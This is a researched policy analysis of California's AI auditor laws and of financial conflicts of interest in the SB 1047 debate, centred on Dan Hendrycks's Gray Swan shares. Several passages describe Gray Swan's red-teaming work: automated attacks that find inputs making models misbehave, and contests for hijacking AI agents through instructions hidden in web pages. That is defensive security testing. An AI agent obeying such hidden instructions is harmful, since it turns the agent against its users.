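The other bill, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit checks the internal controls or systems that a company needs to comply with state law (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)). This definition also covers audits that companies choose to buy, whereas an earlier version of the bill applied only to audits required by state statute, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee explained. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, chaired the committee that had made audits mandatory in SB 1047.

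StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes two laws whose "new audit requirements" fall on auditors. The 2026 laws restrict who may sell audits but don't require developers to buy them. In this respect they are nearly the reverse of SB 1047, which would have forced developers to buy audits and let almost any independent seller provide them.

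Both laws also address auditors' dependence on their customers. SB 813 lets a verification organization take payment from the company it assesses, at "reasonable market rates", but the payment can't depend on the result. This prevents an open bribe but doesn't stop a developer from hiring a more lenient firm the following year. AB 1405 bars an auditor from taking on a client if a financial or business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's objectivity, and from negotiating for a job with the client during the audit. The legislature dropped an earlier provision that would have barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit.

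Auditors have a clearer role in shaping these laws than they had in SB 1047. SB 1047's audit provisions directed the state to take advice from academics, industry, government and the open-source community, but didn't mention auditors. SB 813 lists AI auditors first among the groups the agency may consult. Consulting them makes sense because they know the work, but it also lets them influence the rules that determine which of their competitors qualify.

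The California Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) names Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, as the source of SB 813. Xinhua reported that OpenAI, which might one day pay for audits, supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared California would create its own auditing standards while national and international ones were still developing.

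Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop. MLex (2026) expects other states to follow California's example in 2027 while federal legislation remains stalled. Xinhua reported that OpenAI has urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements, which might also include audits.

The Illinois mandate came less than two years after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so the veto seems to have delayed the market for audits more than prevented it. If Illinois would have acted in any case, the bill's main benefit to auditors would have been an earlier start.

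Small safety startups may not be the main winners in this market. SB 813's definition of an auditor includes universities and nonprofits as well as companies. AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants and accounting firms that meet certain conditions from some of its rules on reporting and independence, because California's accountancy board already regulates them. A new firm that specializes in AI must follow all the rules, which gives established accounting firms an advantage over the specialists whom critics of SB 1047 expected to profit.

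## Did Dan Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan amount to a conflict of interest?

Dan Hendrycks had a conflict of interest for part of 2024, although a smaller one than his critics described. He directed the nonprofit behind one of SB 1047's sponsors, and he held shares in Gray Swan, a startup that sold tools for testing AI models. The bill did not require anyone to buy those tools, but it would probably have made them easier to sell. On July 25, 2024, Gray Swan announced that Hendrycks would give up all his shares. The company had launched publicly nine days earlier, and the legislature passed the bill about five weeks later.

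### Hendrycks's roles and the order of events

Hendrycks was the executive and research director of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. The bill's sponsor was a separate organization, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which 80,000 Hours calls the Center's "advocacy affiliate". The Action Fund's tax status lets it lobby much more freely than the Center can.

Legislators had little reason to notice the distinction between the Center for AI Safety and the Action Fund. When Hendrycks testified before the Assembly Judiciary Committee on July 2, he called the Action Fund "our sister organization", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). But Wiener had just introduced him as the director of "the Center for AI Safety, one of our sponsors".

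Pirate Wires reported that Gray Swan's website listed Hendrycks as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor". In its launch announcement, Gray Swan (2024) said that its leaders included two Carnegie Mellon University faculty members and "two founders of the Center for AI Safety", but did not name them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2024 | Wiener contacts the Center; the Center creates the Action Fund; Wiener asks the Action Fund to co-sponsor a bill |
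| February 7, 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047, and Hendrycks soon defends it in a long thread online |
| June 18 | An Assembly committee adds mandatory outside audits |
| July 2 | Hendrycks testifies for the bill |
| July 16 | Gray Swan launches publicly |
| July 17 | Hendrycks responds online to suggestions of a conflict of interest |
| About July 19 | Pirate Wires publishes its accusation |
| July 25 | Gray Swan announces that Hendrycks will divest |
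| August 28–29 | The legislature passes the bill |
| September 29 | Newsom vetoes it |

One copy of the Pirate Wires article is dated June 19, which must be a mistake because the article describes the July 2 hearing and the July 16 launch. Another copy, from Pirate Wires (2024), has the more plausible date of July 19.

Gray Swan did business without announcing itself until its launch. It has not said publicly when Hendrycks received his shares, so it is unclear how long he held them while promoting the bill. As a co-founder, he almost certainly owned them when he testified two weeks before the launch.

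### What Pirate Wires alleged

Gorrell (2024) made the accusation in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*, an article for the technology and politics publication Pirate Wires. Gorrell argued that Hendrycks had helped write a bill that would create a market for his own company.

Gray Swan launched with two products. Shade automatically attacked a customer's AI model to find inputs that would make it misbehave, and could repeat the attacks whenever the customer changed its software. Cygnet was a small language model that Gray Swan had built from Meta's open-weight Llama 3 and trained to resist such attacks. Anyone could try Cygnet for free, but Gray Swan also invited companies to ask how it could make their own models as resistant.

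Both products corresponded to duties in the bill. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June text required a developer's safety protocol to identify "specific tests" sufficient to provide reasonable assurance about the model's risks. A developer could have used Shade for some of those tests. The developer also had to put reasonable safeguards in place before releasing the model, and could have hired Gray Swan to strengthen them.

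Gorrell focused on Shade, arguing that an accounting firm could audit an AI developer only by using data that such a tool had already collected. His argument overstates the need for Gray Swan, since a developer could have run the tests with its own staff and software. Gray Swan also aimed its launch announcement mainly at ordinary businesses worried that their AI products might give harmful or inaccurate answers. Most of those businesses would never have trained a covered model.

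But some of Gray Swan's work was very close to the bill's subject. Pirate Wires reported that the company had a contract worth about £129,000 with the British government for "robust safeguards and offensive cyber capability measurement". SB 1047 would have required developers to measure whether a model could carry out cyberattacks. Gorrell thought the contract put Gray Swan in a good position to promote a similar law in Britain, though the contract also shows that the company could find customers without such a law.

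Gorrell's most ambitious claim was that Hendrycks could gain "enormous power" over the AI industry by setting the standards for judging models and controlling how those standards were enforced. The bill gave Gray Swan no such role. State officials would have written the safety guidance, and the Attorney General would have brought the lawsuits.

Hendrycks could still have influenced those standards informally, because few good tests existed and he had designed some of them. He told the Judiciary Committee that he had created some of the most widely used benchmarks for AI models and had developed a test related to weapons of mass destruction with the data company Scale AI. He would have had this influence without owning any shares, but the shares could have given him a financial reason to favor tests that Gray Swan's tools could run well.

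### The article's two corrections

Pirate Wires added two editor's notes to the article. In one, it corrected a statement that the Frontier Model Division could designate outside auditors, explaining that the bill merely allowed "third-party audits and compliance partners".

The correction was incomplete, because under the June amendments the Division would have accredited auditors. Any firm that met the requirements could have qualified, but the state would have set those requirements. This doesn't help the case against Hendrycks much, since the Division would have been a public office and Gray Swan had no control over it.

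The other note concerned the Action Fund's origins. Nathan Calvin, the fund's senior policy counsel, told Pirate Wires that the Center had created it after Wiener "approached us about being a co-sponsor". In an earlier interview, Calvin had said that the Center created the fund partly in response to many inquiries from policymakers, including Wiener. Pirate Wires therefore revised its account to say that Wiener contacted the Center, the Center created the Action Fund, and Wiener then asked the Action Fund to co-sponsor the bill.

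In either version Wiener made the first approach, so the Center did not seek a legislator to carry a bill that would help Gray Swan. Wiener also seems to have become interested in AI risk for other reasons. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that a former girlfriend had explained the subject to the senator at someone's request. He also cited a New York Times report that Wiener attended San Francisco salons where people discussed AI.

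### How much of the bill the Action Fund wrote

Gorrell claimed that the Action Fund had written the bill "in all but name". Calvin described a smaller role for the sponsors in *Examining SB 1047, California's Proposed AI Legislation*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast. He said that Wiener had published an outline in 2023 and asked the sponsors to help develop it. They gave technical advice, he said, but Wiener and his legislative director were closely involved and made the final decisions.

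Calvin had an obvious reason to emphasize Wiener's control, but other evidence supports him. Wiener told the Judiciary Committee that he and his staff had held "hundreds of conversations" about AI since early 2023. The bill had two other sponsors, and Astral Codex Ten credits one of them, Economic Security California Action, with the idea for the public computing cluster. Wiener brought Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to the July hearing for technical questions about safety testing. So Hendrycks was not Wiener's only source of expertise, even on safety testing, the subject closest to Gray Swan's business.

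Nevertheless, Goldman (2024) wrote in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that Hendrycks had played "a big role" in drafting SB 1047. It is unclear how much of that work he did himself and how much he left to Calvin and the rest of the Action Fund's staff.

Calvin's reply also doesn't remove the conflict. A senator who makes the final decision may still rely on an adviser to explain which tests work and which safeguards a company can reasonably adopt. If that adviser owns part of a testing company, the senator should know. Wiener's authority limited what a biased adviser could have achieved, but Wiener could correct for a bias only if he knew about it.

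A committee amendment added the requirement for outside audits, which is some evidence that Hendrycks did not design it to benefit his company. But this isn't conclusive, because sponsors often discuss amendments with a committee before it adopts them.

Critics might have had a stronger case if they had asked about the earlier clause on modifications by "third-party experts". It would have helped a company like Gray Swan more directly than the audits, and it was in the bill while the Action Fund was advising Wiener. But there is no sign that Hendrycks proposed it to make money, and many safety researchers with no shares in a testing firm would have wanted it too. The Action Fund also kept supporting the bill after the clause was removed.

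### The difference between auditing and testing

Hendrycks first answered the accusation on July 17. He wrote that the bill's audits resembled the work of the accounting firm PwC, because auditors would ask "did you actually do the stuff you said you did" and not "was your testing good enough?" He added that Gray Swan did not intend or plan to offer the required audits, and that as an adviser he was not involved in any such efforts.

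He was largely right about the audits, but some critics misunderstood the issue, and the accusation became less accurate as people repeated it. Goldman reported in November that critics thought the bill would make companies "use auditing tools", though the bill did not require any particular tool.

But the two kinds of audit were less distinct than Hendrycks suggested. Under the June text, a protocol complied with the law only if it identified tests that would be "sufficient". An auditor who certified compliance might therefore have had to judge whether the testing was good enough. An accounting firm would probably have needed help with that from AI specialists, such as those Gray Swan employed.

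Pirate Wires called Hendrycks's reply "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst". Gorrell noted that Hendrycks had called himself an adviser, while the company's website also called him a co-founder. He also pointed out that a company can change its plans, so having no plan to sell audits was a weak assurance.

Gray Swan's July 25 statement (2024) went further than Hendrycks had. The company said that it was not and "will not be an AI compliance auditing company", that it would not design its products to satisfy the bill's auditing requirements, and that it had no position on SB 1047. It also said its tools were meant for AI developers of every size. This is a good reply to anyone who thought Gray Swan needed the bill to survive.

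It doesn't answer the strongest part of Gorrell's case, which was about demand for tests. A company can refuse to perform audits and still earn more when its customers have to show that they took reasonable care. Gray Swan claimed that its business model was "independent from the provisions of the bill", which is true in the sense that the company could operate without SB 1047, but less convincing as a claim that the bill would not have affected its sales.

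Gray Swan also had a commercial reason to stay neutral. The companies most likely to buy advanced safety tests included OpenAI, Google and Meta, which all objected to the bill. A startup that wanted their business would have gained little by campaigning against them. Gray Swan's neutrality is therefore weak evidence about whether it expected to benefit from the bill.

### How much Hendrycks might have gained

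Gray Swan did not disclose the size of Hendrycks's stake, so nobody outside the company can calculate what the bill might have been worth to him. The amount might still have mattered. As a rough example, if Gray Swan had won a quarter of the extra $10 million a year in sales estimated earlier for the whole testing market, its sales would have risen by $2.5 million a year, about 15 times the value of its British contract.

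If investors had valued the company at ten times its yearly sales, the extra revenue would have added $25 million to its value. An owner with 10 percent of the shares would have been $2.5 million richer on paper. Apart from the contract, every figure here is invented, and Gray Swan might have won no extra business. But the example suggests that a change too small to matter to the AI industry could have mattered a great deal to a founder of a small company.

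### What legislators heard about the stake

At the July 2 hearing, Hendrycks introduced himself as an AI researcher and the director of the Center for AI Safety. He disclosed that the Action Fund co-sponsored the bill and described his research, including his work with Scale AI. He then urged legislators to support "clear requirements around safety testing". According to CalMatters' transcript, neither he nor Wiener mentioned Gray Swan during the discussion of the bill.

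Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who testified against the bill, was more open. He told the committee that he had co-founded four companies, three of which sold AI products in some form. He may have mentioned them mainly to show his experience, but legislators who heard him could take his business interests into account. One supporter, Ari Kagan, also mentioned a startup he had founded.

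Hendrycks doesn't seem to have broken a rule by leaving Gray Swan out of his testimony. When the committee's chair, Ash Kalra, gave witnesses their instructions at the start of the hearing, he did not ask them to disclose financial interests. Each main witness had only about two minutes. Gray Swan had not yet launched publicly, so Hendrycks may not have felt free to name it. He could still have said that he owned part of an unannounced AI safety company, or asked a colleague without a stake to testify in his place.

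Hendrycks might have told Wiener's office about his shares privately. The hearing transcript, the Pirate Wires article and Gray Swan's statements contain no evidence either way, and they don't show that any legislator knew about the shares before July 16. Gray Swan's launch announcement made the connection public that day by advertising the Center's two founders as part of its leadership team. Legislators then had six weeks to learn of it before the final votes, but the Judiciary Committee had already dealt with the bill.

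### Whether the conflict was real or only apparent

Hendrycks had an actual conflict of interest, although the link between the bill and his finances was indirect and uncertain. He was advising on and promoting a bill that would have encouraged AI developers to buy more safety testing while he owned part of a company that sold it, so his work could have affected the value of his stake. Gray Swan understated the problem when it said that he was divesting "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict".

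Others also relied on him in his role. Although he did not vote on the bill and his duty was to a nonprofit rather than the state, the Judiciary Committee heard him as an expert on a subject that most of its members could not evaluate for themselves. A legislator unsure whether the required tests were practical might have given his opinion a lot of weight.

This does not mean that Hendrycks supported the bill for money. He had been warning about catastrophic risks from AI before Wiener introduced it, and the Action Fund kept supporting it after he agreed to give up his shares. If profit had been the main reason for the campaign, the campaign would probably have weakened then. A sincere belief that AI models need more testing could explain both supporting the bill and starting a testing company. Gorrell showed that Hendrycks might profit from the bill, but not that this possibility influenced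 its contents.

The main fault was the delay in disclosure. If Hendrycks had told the committee about Gray Swan on July 2, legislators could have asked whether the bill would bring the company customers, and he could have explained the difference between audits and tests before anyone accused him of hiding something.

### What the divestment left in place

Giving up his shares in Gray Swan was the most important step Hendrycks could take, because he would no longer gain financially if the company's sales grew. He acted quickly, about six days after the Pirate Wires article, but only after people had criticized him in public.

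The Gray Swan statement announced that Hendrycks "has decided to divest his entire financial stake" but did not say when he would complete the transfer, who would receive the shares or whether anyone would pay for them. Giving away or selling the shares could have ended his interest in later profits, unless the terms of a sale paid him more if the company grew. Nothing suggests that he agreed to such terms.

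Hendrycks stayed as an unpaid adviser without equity, and Gray Swan said it looked forward to "his continued contributions to our products and services". He could still have wanted the company to succeed because he had helped found it and its leaders were his colleagues. The statement didn't rule out a paid job or new shares later. These concerns are weaker than ownership, but a stricter remedy would have been for him to leave the company entirely until the bill became law or failed.

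Another founder of the Center for AI Safety was also on Gray Swan's leadership team, but the July 25 statement dealt only with Hendrycks. If that founder still worked at the Center and owned shares in Gray Swan, the two organizations would still have had a financial connection. Gray Swan didn't say in its announcements whether this was so, and critics concentrated on Hendrycks because he was the bill's public advocate.

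### The $20 million figure and his other advisory posts

Some of Hendrycks's supporters later exaggerated what he had given up. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that Hendrycks had a reputation for being "incorruptible", partly because he gave away about $20 million in AI company equity after critics accused him of a conflict of interest. After readers questioned the figure, Alexander added a footnote saying the Gray Swan stake "wasn't worth anywhere near that amount", but Hendrycks says he also turned down $20 million in equity in Elon Musk's xAI.

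The $20 million therefore had nothing to do with Gray Swan, and the evidence for it is Hendrycks's own account. Declining an offer also differs from giving away something one already owns, even if the financial sacrifice is similar.

Hendrycks became a safety adviser to xAI in 2023, and SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025) says he held the position for a symbolic salary of $1 and no equity. He told TIME that he had arranged this to avoid conflicts of interest. So he understood that owning part of an AI company could compromise his work at the Center, which makes it harder to understand why he kept his Gray Swan shares while promoting SB 1047. Because the bill concerned safety testing, a stake in a testing company was at least as sensitive as one in a company building powerful models, though he may have thought that a company selling safety tools posed less of a problem.

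Hendrycks's position at xAI gave him no direct financial reason to support the bill, but it connected him to a company that the law might have covered. Alexander guessed that Hendrycks deserved much of the credit for Musk's endorsement in August. If so, the relationship probably helped the campaign for the bill more than it helped Hendrycks financially.

In November 2024, after Newsom's veto, Hendrycks also became an adviser to Scale AI, which labels data that other companies use to train models. He told Goldman that he would receive $12 a year and no equity, and that he and the company had worked together for the past year to evaluate models' safety and abilities. That collaboration overlapped with the debate over SB 1047, but he had mentioned his work with Scale AI in his testimony, so legislators could have asked him about it.

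### What became of Gray Swan

Gray Swan became an important supplier of safety tests to the kind of company that SB 1047 would have regulated, though it did not become an auditor of legal compliance. In September 2024, the month of the veto, it launched Arena, a website where people compete for prizes by trying to trick AI models into breaking their rules. An October 2024 item in its *Latest News* names OpenAI and Anthropic as companies Gray Swan worked for.

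Gray Swan raised $40 million in May 2026. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) reported that the company had more than 20 customers, including AI labs and other large businesses. Eleven recent system cards, the documents in which labs describe how they tested a model, had cited its work. Shade had become an automated tool that companies could use to attack a model before releasing it, and a newer product, Cygnal, monitored AI systems in use and blocked dangerous behavior.

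By October the labs were also paying for some of Gray Swan's public contests. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI were sponsoring $300,000 in prizes for hijacking AI agents with instructions hidden in web pages and other material the agents would read. Gray Swan also ran private contests for the labs, sometimes with models that had no safeguards, and required participants to sign confidentiality agreements.

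Gorrell was therefore right that leading AI developers would want what Gray Swan sold. He was also partly right that the company's methods might become an industry standard, since Link wrote that labs had built its benchmarks into their safety evaluations. But this happened without SB 1047. Labs wanted to prevent embarrassing or dangerous failures, and businesses that used AI agents wanted to protect their data. The British contract was already a sign of such demand in 2024.

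Gray Swan succeeded without SB 1047, but the bill could still have benefited it. In the same announcement, the company told potential customers that "global regulatory frameworks" were tightening and that the costs of deploying unsecured AI were rising. A company that uses regulation to help sell its products has some stake in regulation. Gray Swan would probably have used SB 1047 in the same way, even if it never performed an audit.

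Hendrycks no longer appears among the company's leaders. Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security*, a page from late 2026, lists Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter as the company's co-founders, along with two other executives. If Hendrycks kept to the divestment, he gained nothing from the $40 million investment. If the investors bought a fifth of the company, for example, it was worth $200 million, and each 1 percent stake after the deal was worth $2 million. Hendrycks may have given up more money than anyone expected in July 2024, and most of it would have come from a business that grew without the law he had supported.

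## What financial interests stood behind the other opponents and supporters?

Investors with large holdings in AI companies led the public campaign against SB 1047, and a philanthropic foundation had given millions of dollars to the nonprofit behind one of the bill's sponsors. Hendrycks was far from the only participant with money connected to the outcome. The table shows whether the public knew about each interest in the summer of 2024 and how directly the bill would have affected it.

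| Person or group | Interest | Publicly known? | Link to the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz (against) | Stakes in OpenAI and many smaller AI companies | Yes, in general terms | Direct for any company training a covered model |
| Y Combinator (against) | Stakes in OpenAI and many startups | Yes, in general terms | Direct for OpenAI, indirect for most startups |
| Fei-Fei Li (against) | Founder of an AI startup | In the news, but reportedly not mentioned with her op-ed | Remote |
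| Zoe Lofgren (against) | Donations from the technology industry; a daughter employed by Google | Yes | Indirect |
| Center for AI Safety (for) | Grants from Open Philanthropy | Yes | No revenue from the bill |
| Dan Hendrycks (for) | Shares in Gray Swan until he divested | Only from July 16 | Indirect, through demand for tests |
| Elon Musk (for) | Ownership of xAI | Yes | Direct if xAI trained a covered model |

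### The venture capital firms

Andreessen Horowitz, which managed $42 billion, ran stopsb1047.com, a website that gave Californians a form letter to send to their legislators. The firm and Y Combinator both said they were defending "the little guy" against the market leaders, but Transformer pointed out that both owned stakes in OpenAI, itself a market leader.

The firms were open about being investors, and Andreessen Horowitz's letter to Wiener mentioned the AI companies in its portfolio. It is harder to tell which of their investments they were protecting because, according to their own argument, the bill would have made OpenAI more valuable by weakening its challengers.

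An investor could run the same public campaign against the bill whether the bill threatened its investments in small companies or only its investment in a large one. Suppose an investor holds $300 million of shares in OpenAI and $500 million in smaller AI companies (both figures are invented). If the bill raised OpenAI's value by 2 percent and cut the smaller companies' value by 3 percent, the investor would gain $6 million and lose $15 million. It would oppose the bill, and it would be right to say that small companies were at risk. If the bill instead cut OpenAI's value by 2 percent and did not affect the smaller companies, the investor would lose $6 million. It would still oppose the bill, and it might still talk about small companies because they attract more sympathy.

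Because the firms held stakes in OpenAI, they could not speak for small companies as a neutral party would, though the stakes don't show that the firms were insincere. An investor also has no reason to defend small companies it hasn't invested in, some of which compete with those it has.

Martin Casado, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz and one of the bill's most forceful critics, said after the veto, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*). He thought he should have a voice in the debate but should not drive it, and he admitted that on SB 1047 he "was actually driving the conversation". He still considered the bill the worst of the hundreds of AI proposals before American legislators because it made developers liable. He hoped that academics and technologists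 would inform policymakers in future.

### Fei-Fei Li and World Labs

Casado's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had invested in a startup founded by Fei-Fei Li, one of the most influential academics to oppose the bill. Li, a Stanford computer scientist often called the "godmother of AI", wrote in an August 2024 op-ed for Fortune that SB 1047 would "harm our budding AI ecosystem". She had founded the startup, World Labs, that April to build AI models of three-dimensional space. By July, investors including Andreessen Horowitz had valued it at more than $1 billion, according to OODA Loop. Fortune's *Fei-Fei Li* later put its initial funding at $230 million and listed Andreessen Horowitz among the lead investors.

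An article quoted in Astral Codex Ten complained that neither Fortune nor the members of Congress who cited the op-ed had mentioned the startup or its investor. Fortune (2024) had itself written about the company in May, but few readers will look up an op-ed writer's investors, and one sentence beneath the op-ed would have told them.

The bill would probably not have affected World Labs soon. Training a single covered model, even at the $100 million minimum, would have used more than 43 percent of the company's initial funding. Li's more plausible conflict of interest was that one of her main investors, Andreessen Horowitz, was campaigning against the bill. There is no evidence that the firm asked her to write the op-ed, and she had an obvious academic reason to worry, because university researchers rely on open-weight models that they could not afford to train.

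Li and Hendrycks were both respected researchers who gave opinions on the bill without telling their audience about their stake in a relevant company. SB 1047 would have affected Gray Swan's sales more directly than World Labs' costs, but the public could have learned about Li's company months before her op-ed, while Gray Swan had not yet launched when Hendrycks testified. Hendrycks also gave up his shares, while Li continued to run World Labs. If an unmentioned stake discredits one of them, it is at least a reason to be wary of the other.

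On the day of the veto, Newsom named Li as one of his advisers on AI policy. The group she joined wrote recommendations that helped shape SB 53, so her stake did not lead her to oppose every AI safety law.

### Zoe Lofgren and other politicians

Representative Zoe Lofgren, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee. She had no vote on the state bill, but Governor Newsom, a fellow Democrat, had reason to listen to her. Roll Call (2024) reported that she told Newsom the bill had "very little public safety benefit", and that eight California Democrats in Congress opposed it.

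Critics pointed to Lofgren's ties to the technology industry. Lovely reported in 2024 that she had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from large technology companies and venture capital. The Intercept reported in 2022 that her daughter was corporate counsel at Google and that former members of her staff had gone to work for Apple, technology trade associations and sympathetic think tanks. During a dispute over antitrust bills, Lofgren said that her daughter's job did not affect her positions, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Democrat Opponent Of Anti-Big Tech Bills*.

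These connections were public and only weakly linked to SB 1047. Google would have had to comply with the bill, but the cost would have been tiny for a company of its size and would hardly have changed a staff lawyer's pay. Donations are a better reason for suspicion because a politician needs them repeatedly. However, companies cannot give directly to federal candidates, so the totals listed under a company's name come from its employees and its political action committee. A representative from Silicon Valley would receive many such donations whatever her views.

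Donors may also gain access to politicians. The House Science Committee Democrats wrote in a letter to the speaker of the California Assembly that their staff "constantly communicate" about AI risks with academics, civil society, open-source developers, companies and venture capitalists. The letter doesn't show whose opinion counted most. Lofgren had also opposed antitrust bills aimed at the largest technology companies. Either a long-held distrust of technology regulation or long-standing closeness to the industry would explain that record.

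The evidence about other politicians is weaker. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that Ron Conway, an investor who gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall election, apparently lobbied against SB 1047. Newsom may have felt indebted to him, but Alexander said he did not fully understand why Conway opposed the bill. He also noted that Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, had a portfolio weighted toward AI, and that Wiener was a possible rival to her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Alexander called these explanations conspiratorial and had no evidence that either decided Pelosi's position on the bill.

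### The money behind the supporters

The Center for AI Safety had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, according to Pirate Wires. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, is a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money or time. Many effective altruists consider AI a threat to human survival.

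Much less public evidence shows who paid for the other two sponsors' work on the bill. Teenagers founded Encode Justice to give young people a voice on AI. Economic Security California Action is part of the Economic Security Project, a progressive organization that Chris Hughes, another Facebook co-founder, helped start. Its CalCompute proposal was a policy goal, not a source of income, and neither sponsor sold anything the bill required developers to buy.

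Some supporters had an economic interest that the bill would not have served. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, said it supported the bill partly because its members feared that AI would copy their voices and take their work. SB 1047 would not have protected an actor's voice. The union could have gained only if the bill had slowed AI development in general.

Musk had a larger and more direct stake than any other prominent supporter. If xAI had trained a covered model, it would have had to pay for the same safety plans and audits as OpenAI, so his endorsement went against at least part of his interest. The public knew he owned xAI and could weigh his opinion accordingly.

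### Whether a philanthropic network captured the debate

Critics of effective altruism make a broader accusation than a conflict of interest. A single foundation can pay for research on catastrophic risk, for the organization that helps draft a bill, and for experts who then recommend it. A legislator may think several independent people have reached the same conclusion when they all depend on one source of money. Many experts whom Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed had a similar worry about AI companies' influence on academics.

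The usual reply to criticism of ideological funding is that it differs from a financial stake. If SB 1047 had become law, Andreessen Horowitz's investments might have lost value, but Open Philanthropy would not have made money from its grants. Foundations also fund advocacy on climate, abortion and gun laws, and people rarely call it capture when a group persuades legislators to agree with its donors.

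Public opinion also makes it harder to argue that a small network forced its preferences on an unwilling state. Californians favored the bill by 62 percent to 25 in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on, according to Astral Codex Ten. However, many respondents had probably never heard of the bill before the pollster described it.

Advocates at a nonprofit earn salaries, and an organization whose staff decided that AI was not very dangerous would struggle to renew its grants. The staff therefore have a financial reason to keep believing in the danger. The sums are small compared with a founder's shares, but critics rightly treat a corporate lobbyist's salary as a financial interest, and an advocate's salary is one too.

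People may also want influence for its own sake. A sincere but mistaken activist can cause as much harm as a greedy one, and may be harder to persuade. Carpenter and Moss's account of capture allows for such activists.

Moskovitz, the main donor behind the Center for AI Safety's largest known grants, was also an early investor in Anthropic, a leading AI lab. It is unclear whether the bill would have made that investment more or less valuable, since Anthropic would have borne its costs along with everyone else. Even an investor who plans to give the profits to charity has an interest in the company being profitable. The distinction between ideological and financial motives therefore holds for most of the people who worked on the bill, but is weaker for some of their funders.

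### When a motive matters

A witness's motive matters most on points the listener cannot check. In 2024 these included whether safety tests worked and whether founders would really leave California.

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the bill's tests are unworkable. A disinterested expert would call them unworkable 80 percent of the time if they were, and 20 percent of the time if they weren't. If this expert calls the tests unworkable, the legislator should raise the estimate to 80 percent. An expert whose investments would lose value under the bill might call them unworkable 90 percent of the time if they were, and 60 percent of the time if they weren't. The same testimony from this expert should raise the estimate only to 60 percent.

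Anyone can check a claim about what the bill says by reading the bill, whoever makes it. Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) answered Lofgren's objections on that basis, under seven headings, and did not mention her donors or her daughter.

In her letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats published, Lofgren objected that the bill relied on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that "does not yet exist". Wiener replied that the institute had recently published a detailed draft. Both were right, since there was a draft but no final version, and this could be established without knowing who had donated to Lofgren.

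They also disagreed about the shutdown requirement. Wiener told Lofgren that the bill clearly exempted copies outside a developer's possession, but the text still had the gap that Andreessen Horowitz had noticed. Li had made a similar objection to the "kill switch" in her op-ed. She may have exaggerated the damage to open-source AI, but the opponents had found a real flaw, regardless of their investments.

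Even so, checking each statement isn't always enough, because a witness with a stake in the bill can mislead by choosing which true facts to mention. A venture capitalist might detail the cost of an audit but omit the $100 million threshold, and a safety advocate might describe a bioweapon without saying how uncertain the tests are. Knowing the witness's interest helps a legislator guess what was left out.

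### Political spending since 2025

Both sides have spent far more on politics since the veto. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reported that the super PAC Leading the Future began operating in August 2025 with $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future set out to defeat candidates who favored stricter AI regulation.

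Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) uses federal filings to identify Leading the Future's largest donors as Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and Greg and Anna Brockman, who gave $25 million together. In the fall, Greg Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he did not plan to give a second $25 million, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

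A rival network, Public First, supports tighter regulation. Anthropic has given $40 million to the network's affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that Anthropic had barred the nonprofit from using its money on elections. Anthropic's money can still support election spending indirectly, because paying for other advocacy lets the network spend more of its other donations on candidates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million that could go toward elections.

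The available totals measure different things and should not be added together.

| What the figure counts | Amount |
|---|---|
| Gifts from AI companies and leading figures on both sides to super PACs and groups that need not name their donors, by September 2026 | Over $180 million |
| Spending by both networks in the 2026 primaries | $50.7 million |
| Spending on federal candidates by super PACs favoring lighter regulation, to November 6, 2026 | $27.9 million |
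| Spending on federal candidates by super PACs favoring stricter regulation, to November 6, 2026 | $44.4 million |

The largest figure comes from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), the primary total comes from Sledge, and the other two come from Gage. The $44.4 million includes spending by groups backed by teachers' unions and Democratic donors, so not all of it came from people who work on AI safety.

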